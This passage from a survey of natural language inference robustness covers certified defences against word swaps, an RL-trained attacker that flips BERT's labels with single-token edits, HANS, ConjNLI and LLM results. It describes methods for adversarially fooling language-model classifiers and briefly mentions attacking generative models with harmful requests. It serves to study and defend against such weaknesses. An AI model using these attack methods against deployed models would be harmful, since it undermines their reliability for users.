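This protection lowered the bag-of-words model's accuracy on unaltered SNLI pairs from 83% to 79%, and each pass through the training data took two to four times as long. Jia and colleagues found that their robust film-review models fitted even the training data less well, and making the networks larger didn't solve this.

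The guarantee also covers only a fixed list of swaps. For each word, the list contains at most eight close neighbours that a language model accepts in the original sentence. TextFooler considers up to 50 candidates per word, so a certificate doesn't rule out a successful TextFooler attack. The guarantee doesn't cover insertions, deletions or changes to the premise either. If a listed swap changes the correct label, the certified prediction stays the same and is therefore wrong.

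Giving all near-synonyms the same vector, a seemingly easier defence, can also merge words with opposite meanings. When Jia and colleagues merged every word with its neighbours, then with its neighbours' neighbours, and so on, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Later guarantees

The certified SNLI models were small, and interval bounds become loose in networks with many layers. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) extended guarantees to BERT by treating the model as a black box. The method makes many random substitutions in a text, combines the model's answers, and tests statistically whether any permitted swap could change the combined answer. Ye, Gong and Liu tested it on film and product reviews, not on NLI.

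Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, criticise interval bounds as slow and too conservative, and object that most certified defences assume the defender knows the attacker's synonym list. They train a network so that small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. On film reviews, one pass of training a recurrent network took 25 seconds with this method and almost five minutes with interval bounds.

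Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also limit how fast that rate of change can vary, which matters when several swaps act together. They report up to 23.4 points more accuracy under attack than the 2025 method, but the comparison seems to favor the new method. Its 90.7% on a question-sorting task counts only questions the model got right before the attack. The model got 63.3% of all questions right before the attack, so it still answers about 57% of them all correctly under attack, while the earlier method's 67.3% appears to be a share of all questions. Both papers test on reviews and question topics, so the 2019 models remain the clearest example of certified word-swap robustness for NLI.

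### An attacker that learns from its target

TextFooler uses the same synonym list whatever model it attacks. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) described an attacker that learns which replacements work against a particular model. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward.

The attacker is a version of BERT that proposes tokens, meaning words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Chen and colleagues keep most of it fixed and train only about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters. A training step goes like this:

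1. Take a pair from the training data and choose some positions at random, in the premise, the hypothesis or both.
2. Let the attacker propose new tokens for those positions.
3. Give the altered pair to the target model. The reward is the drop in the correct label's probability.
4. Adjust the attacker so that tokens with high rewards become more likely.

The attacker must query the target for its probabilities throughout training, but it has no access to the target's gradients. Chen and colleagues don't include those queries in the figures they report for each attack.

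In the test, the trained attacker may change only the hypothesis, as in earlier work. It deletes each token in turn to find which matter most, much as TextFooler does, and picks the top three. It then tries up to 40 replacements for each until the label changes or it runs out of queries. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each attack, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Test pairs | RL-ATTACK | Same attacker before training | TextFooler |
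|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.0% (13) | 5.7% (18) | 4.0% (60) |
| MultiNLI matched | 0.9% (15) | 3.0% (14) | 9.6% (78) |
| MultiNLI mismatched | 0.8% (16) | 2.1% (32) | 8.3% (86) |

Training improved the attack on all three sets, but the untrained attacker was already very strong and did much better than TextFooler on MultiNLI. A likely reason is that it has no synonym list, part-of-speech filter or grammar check, so it can replace words with almost anything.

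In Chen and colleagues' example, the premise is "In this network, Bin Ladin's agenda stood out" and the hypothesis is "Bin Ladin's agenda stood out among those people." The attack replaced the final full stop with "g", turning "people" into "peopleg". BERT's prediction changed from entailment, with 92% confidence, to neutral, with 58%. A reader would take the change for a typing error and keep the original label, so BERT's new answer is wrong, but the attack did not swap a word for a synonym.

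Chen and colleagues measured similarity in meaning only automatically, with the same sentence encoder that TextFooler uses. Their attack scored between 0.65 and 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.58 for TextFooler. Their reward formula can include similarity, but they set its weight to zero for NLI, so the attacker learned only to lower the correct label's probability.

The higher similarity scores are weak evidence that meaning survived, because such scores closely follow the share of words changed. Chen and colleagues report changing 5.1% of words on SNLI and about 3% on MultiNLI. These percentages must count the premise as well as the hypothesis, since one word is already 12.5% of an eight-word hypothesis, whereas TextFooler's 18.5% counts only the hypothesis. An average SNLI pair has roughly 22 words, so one word is 4.5% of it, which suggests that the attack usually changes about one token.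 If the similarity scores also cover both sentences, the unchanged premise raises them.

Attackers who see only the predicted label can do about as much damage if they make many queries. Chen and colleagues list four such attacks that lower BERT's accuracy on SNLI to 1.3%, each using about 1,000 queries per sentence pair.

All these NLI results are for BERT classifiers, a type of model from 2018, fine-tuned on SNLI or MultiNLI. They show that attacks on such classifiers have become more efficient, but they do not show whether the large language models of 2026 misjudge entailment when someone changes a word. Chen and colleagues also attacked some generative models, but only to test whether they would answer harmful requests.

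There is less evidence on word swaps against prompted models. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) replaced words in XNLI, a multilingual NLI test, with words that BERT models predicted from the context. It reports that Gemini 1.5 Flash was vulnerable in every language tested, and it also ran the same kind of test on the small model Llama 3.2-3B. But the program that made the swaps didn't search for ones that would fool the model. A word that fits the context can also easily change the meaning, as when "The child is at the beach" becomes "The child is at the pool", and some of the lost accuracy may come from swaps like that.

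## 2019: HANS, a test built from the premise's own words

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). Unlike word-swap attacks, which bring new words into a sentence pair, HANS uses only words from the premise in its hypotheses. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic will label every pair an entailment, which is wrong for exactly half of them.

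### Three nested heuristics

HANS tests whether models rely on three heuristics. A model using the lexical overlap heuristic predicts entailment for any hypothesis made of the premise's words, in any order. With the subsequence heuristic, it does so only if the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. With the constituent heuristic, that run must also be a grammatical unit of the premise, such as a complete clause.

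Each heuristic is a special case of the one before. Every constituent is an unbroken run of words, and every unbroken run contains only the premise's words, so a model that follows the overlap heuristic makes all the mistakes the other two produce. A narrower heuristic produces only some of the mistakes of a broader one. Given "The senator near the lawyer danced", a model that follows the subsequence heuristic accepts "The lawyer danced", but one that follows the constituent heuristic doesn't, because "the lawyer" belongs with "near", not "danced".

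The table gives a pair where each heuristic works and one where it fails.

| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. | The actor advised the lawyer. | Yes |
| | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. | No |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. | Tourists helped the lawyer. | Yes |
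| | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | No |
| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. | The actor slept. | Yes |
| | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. | No |

### Why MultiNLI rewards them

These rules work well on MultiNLI, probably because its crowdworkers, like SNLI's, sometimes wrote hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs whose hypothesis uses only the premise's words. The hypothesis follows in 2,158 of them and doesn't in 261, so always answering "entailment" for these pairs is right 89% of the time. The narrower heuristics are each right about 95% of the time. The subsequence heuristic is right for 1,274 pairs and wrong for 72, and the constituent heuristic is right for 1,004 and wrong for 58.

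In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning that a missing "not" means contradiction, and still follow the overlap heuristic everywhere else. That leaves 128 exceptions in a training set of 392,702 pairs. One of the 128 has the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

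### How HANS works

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each heuristic, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. One template makes pairs like "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran", varying the nouns, prepositions and verbs. A program generated 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates. In the overlap pairs, the second sentence is never a subsequence of the first, and in the subsequence pairs, it is never a constituent of the first, so each set tests cases the narrower heuristics don't cover.

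One of the test's two controls rules out plausibility as an explanation for a model's answers. If a premise said that the student read the book, a model could reject "The book read the student" just because books can't read. McCoy and colleagues therefore chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination. Most of the nouns are people, such as doctors and senators, who see, help or advise one another.

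The other control in HANS is to use only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in each construction relevant to the sentence pair. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" doesn't entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can't be expected to get this right if "believed" is never followed by a whole clause in its training data.

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction are hard to tell apart in these pairs. For example, "The actor was helped by the judge" does not entail "The actor helped the judge." The pair could be neutral, since the actor may also have helped the judge. But the first sentence seems to imply that the help went only one way, so the pair could also be a contradiction under the loose definitions that NLI uses.

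The models had learned three labels, so McCoy and colleagues took the most probable one and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. They could instead have added the neutral and contradiction probabilities and compared the total with entailment. If a model gave entailment 40%, neutral 35% and contradiction 25%, the first rule would yield entailment and the second non-entailment, at 60%. The choice made little difference because the models almost always put more than half of the probability on one label, including when they wrongly answered entailment.

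### The scores

McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI: the word-alignment model, ESIM, BERT and SPINN, which combines a sentence's words step by step according to its grammatical tree. The last six columns give accuracy on HANS, first where the heuristic gives the right answer and then where it gives the wrong one.

| Model | MultiNLI | Right: overlap | Right: subsequence | Right: constituent | Wrong: overlap | Wrong: subsequence | Wrong: constituent |
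|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word alignment | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Random guessing would score 50% in each of the six HANS columns. The models labeled nearly every example as entailment, as a model following the overlap heuristic would.

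BERT's few successes were spread unevenly across sentence types. It scored 39% on pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". It correctly rejected about half of the hypotheses taken from a clause after "if" or "unless", but none of those taken from the main clause, such as "The lawyer danced" from "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced".

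BERT probably understood less than even the 39% suggests. On conjunction pairs where the hypothesis does follow, such as "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" and "The secretaries saw the actors", BERT scored 77%, by far its lowest score on any entailment template. It therefore wrongly answered non-entailment for 23% of these pairs, compared with the 39% of pairs where that answer was correct. The word "and" seems mostly to have made BERT less likely to answer entailment, whether or not the hypothesis followed.

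People find HANS harder than MultiNLI too. Crowdworkers averaged about 92% on MultiNLI but 76% on HANS, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded the 105 workers who failed any of ten easy check questions, leaving 95. Some of the constructions are known to mislead readers. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some people say that Jerry played the violin. Three linguists who hadn't heard of the project scored 97%, so the labels are sound.

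The crowdworkers' mistakes look different from the models', though. Workers scored 75% where the answer was entailment and 77% where it wasn't, so they weren't answering entailment just because the words matched.

### The network or the data?

The models might fail because their networks can't represent the grammar, or because training on MultiNLI does too little to make them use it. SPINN did better than ESIM and the word-alignment model on the subsequence and constituent pairs after training on the same data. McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that MultiNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics, which SPINN's tree structure helps it use. This is weak support, since SPINN's best score was 11%. SPINN also got fewer entailment pairs right than the other two models, so some of its advantage may come from answering "entailment" slightly less often.

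BERT's results are a better reason to blame the data. Yoav Goldberg had found that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling the subject of a sentence from its object. Yet after training on MultiNLI, it scored 0% on the HANS examples that swapped the two. McCoy and colleagues doubt that training on a comparatively small dataset erased this knowledge. They think it more likely that MultiNLI didn't teach BERT to use it for inference.

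They then retrained all four models on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new pairs made from the HANS templates. BERT and ESIM scored 99% or more on every part of HANS, and their accuracy on MultiNLI rose slightly. The word-alignment model reached only 26% on the overlap pairs where the heuristic fails, and its MultiNLI accuracy fell six points. It ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "The doctors visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctors", however much data it is trained on. Its architecture limits it in a way that ESIM's did not, even though ESIM had scored about 1% on the same pairs before retraining.

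To check whether BERT had just memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues left six templates out of the extra data, tested the models on those six, and repeated this until they had covered all 30. On the templates left out of its training, BERT scored 100% for subject-object swaps and 97% for pairs like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager".

BERT did much worse on passives. When the extra data contained only passive premises that entail their hypotheses, it scored 0% on those that don't, and vice versa. So it had learned a single answer for passive sentences and still wasn't distinguishing who did what to whom.

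The extra data also helped on a test of comparisons by Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues. For example, if a cat is not nastier than a dog, it doesn't follow that the dog is not nastier than the cat. BERT's accuracy on such pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect the gain was smaller for long sentences because most HANS sentences are short.

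### A few hundred swapped sentences

Like inoculation by fine-tuning, retraining on the test's own templates mainly shows what a network can fit. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) used far fewer examples, made from MultiNLI's own sentences, to test whether BERT lacks the grammar it needs for NLI or has it but fails to apply it. If BERT has the grammar, a few examples of one construction should also improve its accuracy on others. Otherwise, it should need many examples of each construction.

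Their best method swaps the subject and object of a sentence. For example, it pairs the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labels the pair neutral. Some of these labels are wrong, because a premise like "The buyer met the seller" probably does entail "The seller met the buyer." Accuracy on MultiNLI still stayed at 84%.

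BERT scored 53% on HANS's subject-object swaps when trained on MultiNLI plus 101 such pairs, and 100% with 405 pairs, about 0.1% of the size of the training set. On all the overlap pairs where the heuristic fails, BERT averaged 28% over 100 training runs without the added pairs. Adding the largest set, 1,215 pairs, raised its accuracy to 73%.

Much of that gain came from constructions that weren't in the added data. Accuracy rose from 41% to 89% on pairs with phrases like "behind the manager" and from 33% to 83% on pairs with relative clauses. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words didn't help, so BERT needed grammatical examples. These results are good evidence that BERT already had much of the grammar but wasn't using it.

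The method helped much less with subsequence pairs, and BERT scored only 13% on passives. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may lack a good representation of the passive, in which case it would need many examples. That fits the earlier retraining experiment, where BERT mastered passives after 1,000 pairs of each kind but couldn't generalise from one kind to the other.

### Larger pretrained models

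Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, tested larger models without adding any examples. RoBERTa uses BERT's architecture but was pre-trained on about ten times as much text before being fine-tuned on MultiNLI.

| Model, trained on MultiNLI | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's network without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
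| BERT, base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT, large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa, base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa, large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

The HANS scores combine both labels, so a model that always predicts entailment gets 50%. BERT base did better here than in the original test, where its combined score was about 54%, because Tu and colleagues trained it longer. Its accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Researchers usually stop training when the MultiNLI score levels off, so they get a model that relies more on the heuristics.

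Tu and colleagues found that pretraining alone did not stop the larger models from relying on word overlap. They counted 727 pairs in MultiNLI where the premise contains all the hypothesis's words but doesn't entail it. McCoy and colleagues had found 261, presumably because they matched words more strictly. Tu and colleagues then sorted all the non-entailment pairs by overlap and removed more and more of them, starting with the highest. After they removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models did little better on HANS than guessing. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause such a drop.

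MultiNLI contains too few counterexamples for a network trained from scratch, but pretraining makes a network much better at learning from those few.

HANS is also easy to learn once a model has seen its templates. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS pairs, they all quickly reached 100%. With the same number of examples from PAWS, a test that asks whether two sentences with the same words are paraphrases, the models reached only around 90%. Sentences in PAWS average about 21 words, compared with 9 in HANS. A high HANS score after training on similar pairs therefore doesn't mean a model can handle word order in more complicated sentences.

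Researchers still use BERT and HANS to test ways of removing shortcuts. In *UNMASK* (2026), an ordinary BERT base model scored 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on the overlap pairs where the heuristic fails. Searching the training data for suspicious patterns and training the model to rely on them less raised these scores to 63.8% and 54.3%, though the second score varied widely between runs. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports a similar overall score of 62.8% for its method, but only 23.6% on the constituent pairs where the heuristic fails. The method's automatic search never identified word overlap as a shortcut because it could not represent how the premise and hypothesis relate.

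### HANS scores of language models

Language models that answer from a prompt, without training on MultiNLI, did poorly on HANS at first. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), a model with 530 billion parameters scored 51.6% with no solved examples in the prompt, 60.0% with one and 73.2% with several. The much smaller GPT-2 stayed near 50% in all three settings. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) found that GPT-3 still did much worse on subsequence and constituent pairs when the heuristic was wrong than when it was right.

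Yuan and colleagues tested several chat models on 3,000 pairs for each heuristic. The table shows accuracy only on pairs where the heuristic gives the wrong answer, first with no examples in the prompt and then with three random examples from MultiNLI.

| Model | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% → 99% | 74% → 71% | 80% → 92% |
| Gemini Pro | 98% → 93% | 49% → 37% | 47% → 30% |
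| GPT-3.5 | 84% → 39% | 58% → 23% | 40% → 9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 41% → 4% | 54% → 3% | 35% → 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 96% → 85% | 74% → 58% | 76% → 48% |

GPT-4 did well on the overlap pairs that BERT got wrong, but it still misclassified about a quarter of the subsequence pairs. Prompting it to reason step by step raised its constituent score to 94% but lowered its subsequence score to 61%. Gemini Pro made a similar subsequence error on the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers". Its written reasoning was that "The professor recommended the bankers" was syntactically identical and therefore followed.

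Mistral 7B's high zero-shot scores mostly reflect a tendency not to answer "entailment", since it got only about half of the entailment pairs right.

The MultiNLI examples made Llama 2 70B behave almost like the 2019 models, scoring nearly 100% where the heuristics are right and under 4% where they are wrong. But examples helped the base models that Madaan and colleagues tested, on HANS as on other datasets. This may be because their examples came from HANS itself and could show the model that word overlap isn't enough for entailment, which three random MultiNLI pairs are very unlikely to do. Madaan and colleagues also searched the training text of two models they had built themselves and found almost no HANS pairs, so memorised answers probably don't explain the improvement.

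Examples in a prompt can also teach a model a new shortcut. *DecodingTrust* (2023) prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with HANS pairs in which a particular construction appeared with a particular label. For some constructions, including passives, these examples misled both models, GPT-3.5 more easily.

The newest scores are for small open models. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested seven models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. On 300 HANS pairs, the five with at least 3 billion parameters scored between 89% and 94%. The two smallest, with 0.4 and 0.8 billion, scored 74% and 68%. These two did fairly well on the overlap and subsequence pairs, but they got only 16% and 21% right on the constituent pairs where the heuristic fails. More than half of the sample consists of constituent pairs, which lowers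 the two models' overall scores.

Delaunay also tested two ordinary language models. Gemma 4 8B scored 81% when it had to answer immediately and 92% when it could reason first. When it had to write its answer in a structured format with a short justification, it made the opposite mistake from BERT, answering entailment for only 22% of the pairs and missing more than half of the real entailments.

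Qwen3.5-4B scored 89% without reasoning. With reasoning, it correctly answered 99.5% of the pairs it finished, but it often reached the 2,048-token limit before finishing, which lowered its overall score to 81%. The pairs it finished may have been the easier ones. Still, such a high score from a model with 4 billion parameters suggests that HANS is no longer hard for models with enough room to reason, though Delaunay did not test the largest commercial models.

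## 2020: ConjNLI, a test of inferences with "and", "or", "but" and "nor"

*ConjNLI* (Saha, Nie and Bansal, 2020) tests whether models understand "and", "or", "but" and "nor". These words are coordinating conjunctions, and the phrases they join are conjuncts. The test uses real sentences from Wikipedia, whereas the sentences in HANS all come from templates.

In the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of grammatically annotated English, 38.8% of sentences contain "and", "or" or "but". About 30% of SNLI's pairs also contain a conjunction, but few of those pairs test its meaning. Saha and colleagues examined 100 of them and found that 72 had the same conjuncts in both sentences, as in "Man and woman sitting on the sidewalk" and "Man and woman are sitting".

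### The Boolean rules

In Boolean logic, "A and B" is true when both parts are true, and "A or B" is true when at least one part is. This determines the label when the hypothesis drops or adds a conjunct:

| Form of the longer sentence | Hypothesis drops B | Hypothesis adds B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | entailment | neutral |
| A or B | neutral | entailment |
| not (A or B) | entailment | neutral |

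For example, "He is a Worcester resident and a member of the Democratic Party" entails "He is a member of the Democratic Party". Swapping the premise and hypothesis makes the pair neutral, because a member of the party may or may not live in Worcester.

The last row follows from a rule about negation:

not (A or B) = (not A) and (not B)

If the devices in an experiment "did not produce gravity or anti-gravity", they did not produce gravity. Likewise, "neither French nor English" implies "not French". A model therefore has to detect whether an "or" falls under a negation to determine whether dropping a conjunct gives a valid inference.

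### Where English departs from the rules

An album whose total running time is "9 minutes and 9 seconds" does not have a total running time of 9 minutes. The "and" joins two numbers into a single quantity, so Saha and colleagues label the pair a contradiction. They acknowledge that people sometimes round such figures, but they label pairs by their literal meaning. Similarly, if flooding and landslides killed 3,185 people in total, the landslides alone did not kill 3,185. Names can't be split at "and" either, since someone who coached football at Franklin and Marshall College may never have worked at a Franklin College.

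Whether "and" follows the Boolean rule often depends on the verb phrase. *What does the Failure to Reason with "Respectively" in Zero/Few-Shot Settings* (Cui, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives an example: if John and Mary smiled, then John smiled, but if they earn 200 dollars, they might earn that much each or only together.

"Or" is more varied, and Saha and colleagues distinguish three uses:

- **Exclusive alternatives.** A singer who began recording "in 1889 or 1890" started in one of those years, and the sentence leaves open which.
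- **Restatement.** A tower that will rise "64 stories or 711 ft" will rise 711 feet, because both phrases give the same height.
- **Options.** A footballer who "can play as a striker or a midfielder" can play as a midfielder.

Dropping a conjunct gives a neutral pair in the first case and an entailment in the other two. Saha and colleagues count the "or" in the recording date as non-Boolean because the two years can't both be right, but ordinary Boolean "or" gives the same neutral label. They call the footballer's "or" Boolean, although "B" doesn't follow from "A or B" in Boolean logic. Linguists call that inference "free choice".

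"But" usually works like "and", with an added contrast, but it can also mean "except". If Fowler wrote or co-wrote "all but one of the songs", it's false that Fowler wrote or co-wrote all of them.

### Building the test

Saha and colleagues made the pairs in four steps:

1. Collect Wikipedia sentences with conjunctions, including some with several conjunctions, negations or words like "all".
2. Run a parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure, and take the phrases on either side of the conjunction as the conjuncts.
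3. Make a second sentence by removing or replacing one conjunct. Swapping the premise and hypothesis of a removal pair gives a pair in which the hypothesis adds a conjunct.
4. Discard ungrammatical pairs by hand, and have two experts label the rest.

The program replaced a word with an opposite or another word of the same kind. It raised numbers by one and swapped people's names for others chosen at random from the dataset.

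The two annotators had worked on NLI before and studied ten explained examples before they started labeling. Saha and colleagues did not use crowdworkers because the same edit can produce different labels, as the Worcester and running-time examples show. The annotators labeled the pairs separately, discussed their disagreements, and kept only the pairs they could agree on. This left 1,623 pairs, split into a development set of 623 and a test set of 1,000.

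Before the discussion, their agreement was 0.83 by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. If each annotator chose labels in the proportions of the finished set (33% entailment, 46% neutral and 21% contradiction), two annotators would agree by chance on 0.33² + 0.46² + 0.21², or about 36%, of the pairs. A kappa of 0.83 would then mean that the experts agreed on about 89% of the pairs, which is high for such difficult cases.

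### The scores

| Model | Trained on | Development set of the training data | ConjNLI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI | 90.9% | 59.4% |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 84.1% | 61.4% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI | 91.9% | 63.5% |
| RoBERTa | MultiNLI | 87.6% | 65.5% |

The older ESIM model got 53.1%. Always answering "neutral" would get 46.7%, so even the best model beat that by only 19 points.

A version of RoBERTa given only the hypothesis scored 35%. Saha and colleagues take this as evidence that their hypotheses don't reveal the labels. But ConjNLI has no expert-labeled training set, so this model was presumably trained on MultiNLI. If so, the result shows that words that hint at the label in MultiNLI don't help on ConjNLI, but ConjNLI's hypotheses could still contain clues specific to that dataset.

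RoBERTa did best on sentences with "but" (81.5%), followed by "and" (65.4%) and "or" (59.9%). Saha and colleagues attribute the low score on "or" to its several meanings, and the high score on "but" to its fewer non-Boolean uses.

One of the experts also sorted the development set into Boolean and non-Boolean pairs. About a third were non-Boolean, and RoBERTa got 58% of these right, compared with 68% of the Boolean ones. This gap explains little of the drop from MultiNLI, because even the Boolean score is almost 20 points below RoBERTa's MultiNLI score.

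Some of the errors have little to do with conjunctions. One premise says that India measures 3,214 km from north to south and 2,933 km from east to west, and the hypothesis changes the second figure to 2,934. RoBERTa wrongly labelled this pair as entailment, which is a numerical error like those in the 2018 stress tests. ConjNLI's replacement pairs test names, numbers and opposites as well as conjunctions, so a single accuracy figure doesn't separate these skills.

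### Replacing "and" with "either-or"

Saha and colleagues isolated the effect of the conjunction better by taking 100 examples with "and", changing only that word to "either-or", and changing the labels to match. For example, "He received bachelor's degree in 1967 and PhD in 1973" entails that he received a bachelor's degree in 1967. "He either received bachelor's degree in 1967 or PhD in 1973" doesn't establish whether he did, so the label becomes neutral.

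RoBERTa got most of the "and" pairs right and most of the "either-or" pairs wrong, because its prediction did not change for any of the 100. A model following the lexical overlap heuristic would do the same, since the hypothesis repeats the premise's words in both versions. RoBERTa's correct answers on "and" are therefore poor evidence that its predictions depend on the word's meaning.

### Training on labels made by rules

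Expert labels are expensive, so Saha and colleagues generated 15,000 training pairs with the same program and used rules to label them. For "and", they labeled a pair entailment if a conjunct was removed, neutral if one was added, and contradiction if one was replaced. For non-Boolean cases, they labeled a pair neutral if part of a name was removed, and contradiction if a conjunct was removed from a sentence with a word like "total" or "combined".

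If a model trains only on these pairs after MultiNLI, it forgets some of what it learned before. Their method, iterative adversarial fine-tuning, mixes old and new data:

1. Train RoBERTa on all of MultiNLI.
2. Draw a random sample of MultiNLI pairs with conjunctions, as large as the set of rule-labeled pairs.
3. Shuffle the two sets together and train on them for one pass.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a new MultiNLI sample but the same rule-labeled pairs.

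| Training of RoBERTa | MultiNLI | ConjNLI development | ConjNLI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI only | 87.6% | 64.7% | 65.5% |
| Then rule-labeled pairs alone | 76.6% | 67.6% | 66.4% |
| Then the iterative method | 86.9% | 69.2% | 67.9% |

The iterative method avoided most of the forgetting, but the gain on ConjNLI was small. The 4.5-point gain on the development set is probably an overestimate, because Saha and colleagues used that set to choose their settings, including the amount of extra data. The 2.4-point gain on the test set amounts to 24 more correct answers out of 1,000.

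They also gave RoBERTa information about semantic roles, meaning which phrase in a sentence identifies who did something, when or where. This alone raised the test score to 66.3%. Combining it with the iterative method gave 67.1%, slightly worse than the iterative method by itself.

The rules are a large part of the problem. One of the annotators checked 100 of the generated pairs and found that only 70% had the right label. Most errors came from ungrammatical hypotheses and from non-Boolean cases that the rules didn't cover. A model that learned the rules perfectly would therefore be right on roughly 70% of similar pairs, close to what RoBERTa achieved. Most of the improvement from this data came from the first 12,000 pairs, and increasing the number from 15,000 to 18,000 slightly lowered accuracy.

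A more specific flaw is that the rules for "or" assign the same labels as the rules for "and". Saha and colleagues judged that restatements and options were more common in their data than exclusive alternatives, so they labeled removals as entailment and additions as neutral. A model can therefore learn both sets of rules without telling the two words apart, which is the weakness the "either-or" experiment had revealed. Accuracy on "or" rose by only 2.3 points. On sentences with several conjunctions, where the parser makes more mistakes, accuracy fell by three points.

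Every version of the model got one pair wrong. The premise is that 3,000 people died after the earthquakes "due to injuries and disease", and the hypothesis is that disease alone caused the 3,000 deaths. No word like "total" signals that the number covers both causes, so a rule based on such words can't catch this case.

### Why the same method mastered a templated test

*Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* (Richardson, Hu and colleagues, 2019) had tested "and" with sentences generated from templates. A semantic fragment is a small part of a language with exact rules for what its sentences mean, so a program can generate sentence pairs with correct labels. Six of the paper's eight sets cover basic logic: negation, Boolean "and", words like "everyone", counting, "if" and comparisons. The other two cover monotonicity, the rules for replacing a word with a more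 general or more specific one.

BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, averaged 47.3% on the six logic sets. Richardson and colleagues then used a version of inoculation by fine-tuning, training it further on up to 3,000 pairs from a set. They tried many training settings and kept the model with the best average score on the old and new data. BERT's average on the logic sets rose to 98.0%, while its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by only 1.3 points. The word-alignment model reached 71.7% and lost 6.7 points on MultiNLI.

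Saha and colleagues' iterative method raised RoBERTa's score on the Boolean set from 41.5% to 99.8%, with a MultiNLI score of about 86.5%. Given this result, the method's gain of only a few points on ConjNLI isn't due to a general inability of RoBERTa to learn from extra pairs.

The templated training pairs have correct labels and come from the same templates as the test pairs, whereas many ConjNLI training pairs are mislabeled and ConjNLI's sentences are much more varied. Measuring how much each difference matters would require a large expert-labeled training set for ConjNLI.

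The templates are also easier than they look. In the Boolean examples that Richardson and colleagues give, the premise lists people or places, as in "Dustin only visited Portugal and Spain", and the hypothesis says that someone didn't visit somewhere:

- "Dustin didn't visit Spain" is a contradiction.
- "Dustin didn't visit Germany" is an entailment, because of "only".
- "James didn't visit Spain" is neutral.

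A model can get all three right by checking which names match, without using the meaning of "and". If the person is new, the answer is neutral. If the person matches, a matching place means contradiction and a new place means entailment. Richardson and colleagues used new names in the test, but that doesn't prevent this shortcut, because it also works on names the model has never seen. They leave open how far models trained on such narrow sets can generalise, and the contrast with ConjNLI suggests that a score of 99.8% on a templated test is little guide to performance on ordinary sentences.

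### "Respectively"

Cui and colleagues found a similar weakness with "respectively", which pairs up two lists in order. In one premise, Emiliano Zapata and Gerhart Münch died in Morelos and Michoacán, respectively. The team wrote two true and six false hypotheses for each premise. After training on MultiNLI, RoBERTa got 99.7% of the true hypotheses right, but it rejected only 48% of those with swapped pairings, such as "Emiliano Zapata died in Michoacán", and 0.3% of those in which one person died in both places.

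Training on more varied data raised the overall score of DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, from 35% with MultiNLI alone to 68.5% with MultiNLI and three other NLI datasets. When Cui and colleagues removed "respectively" from premises where only one pairing made sense, DeBERTa's best score was 43.7%.

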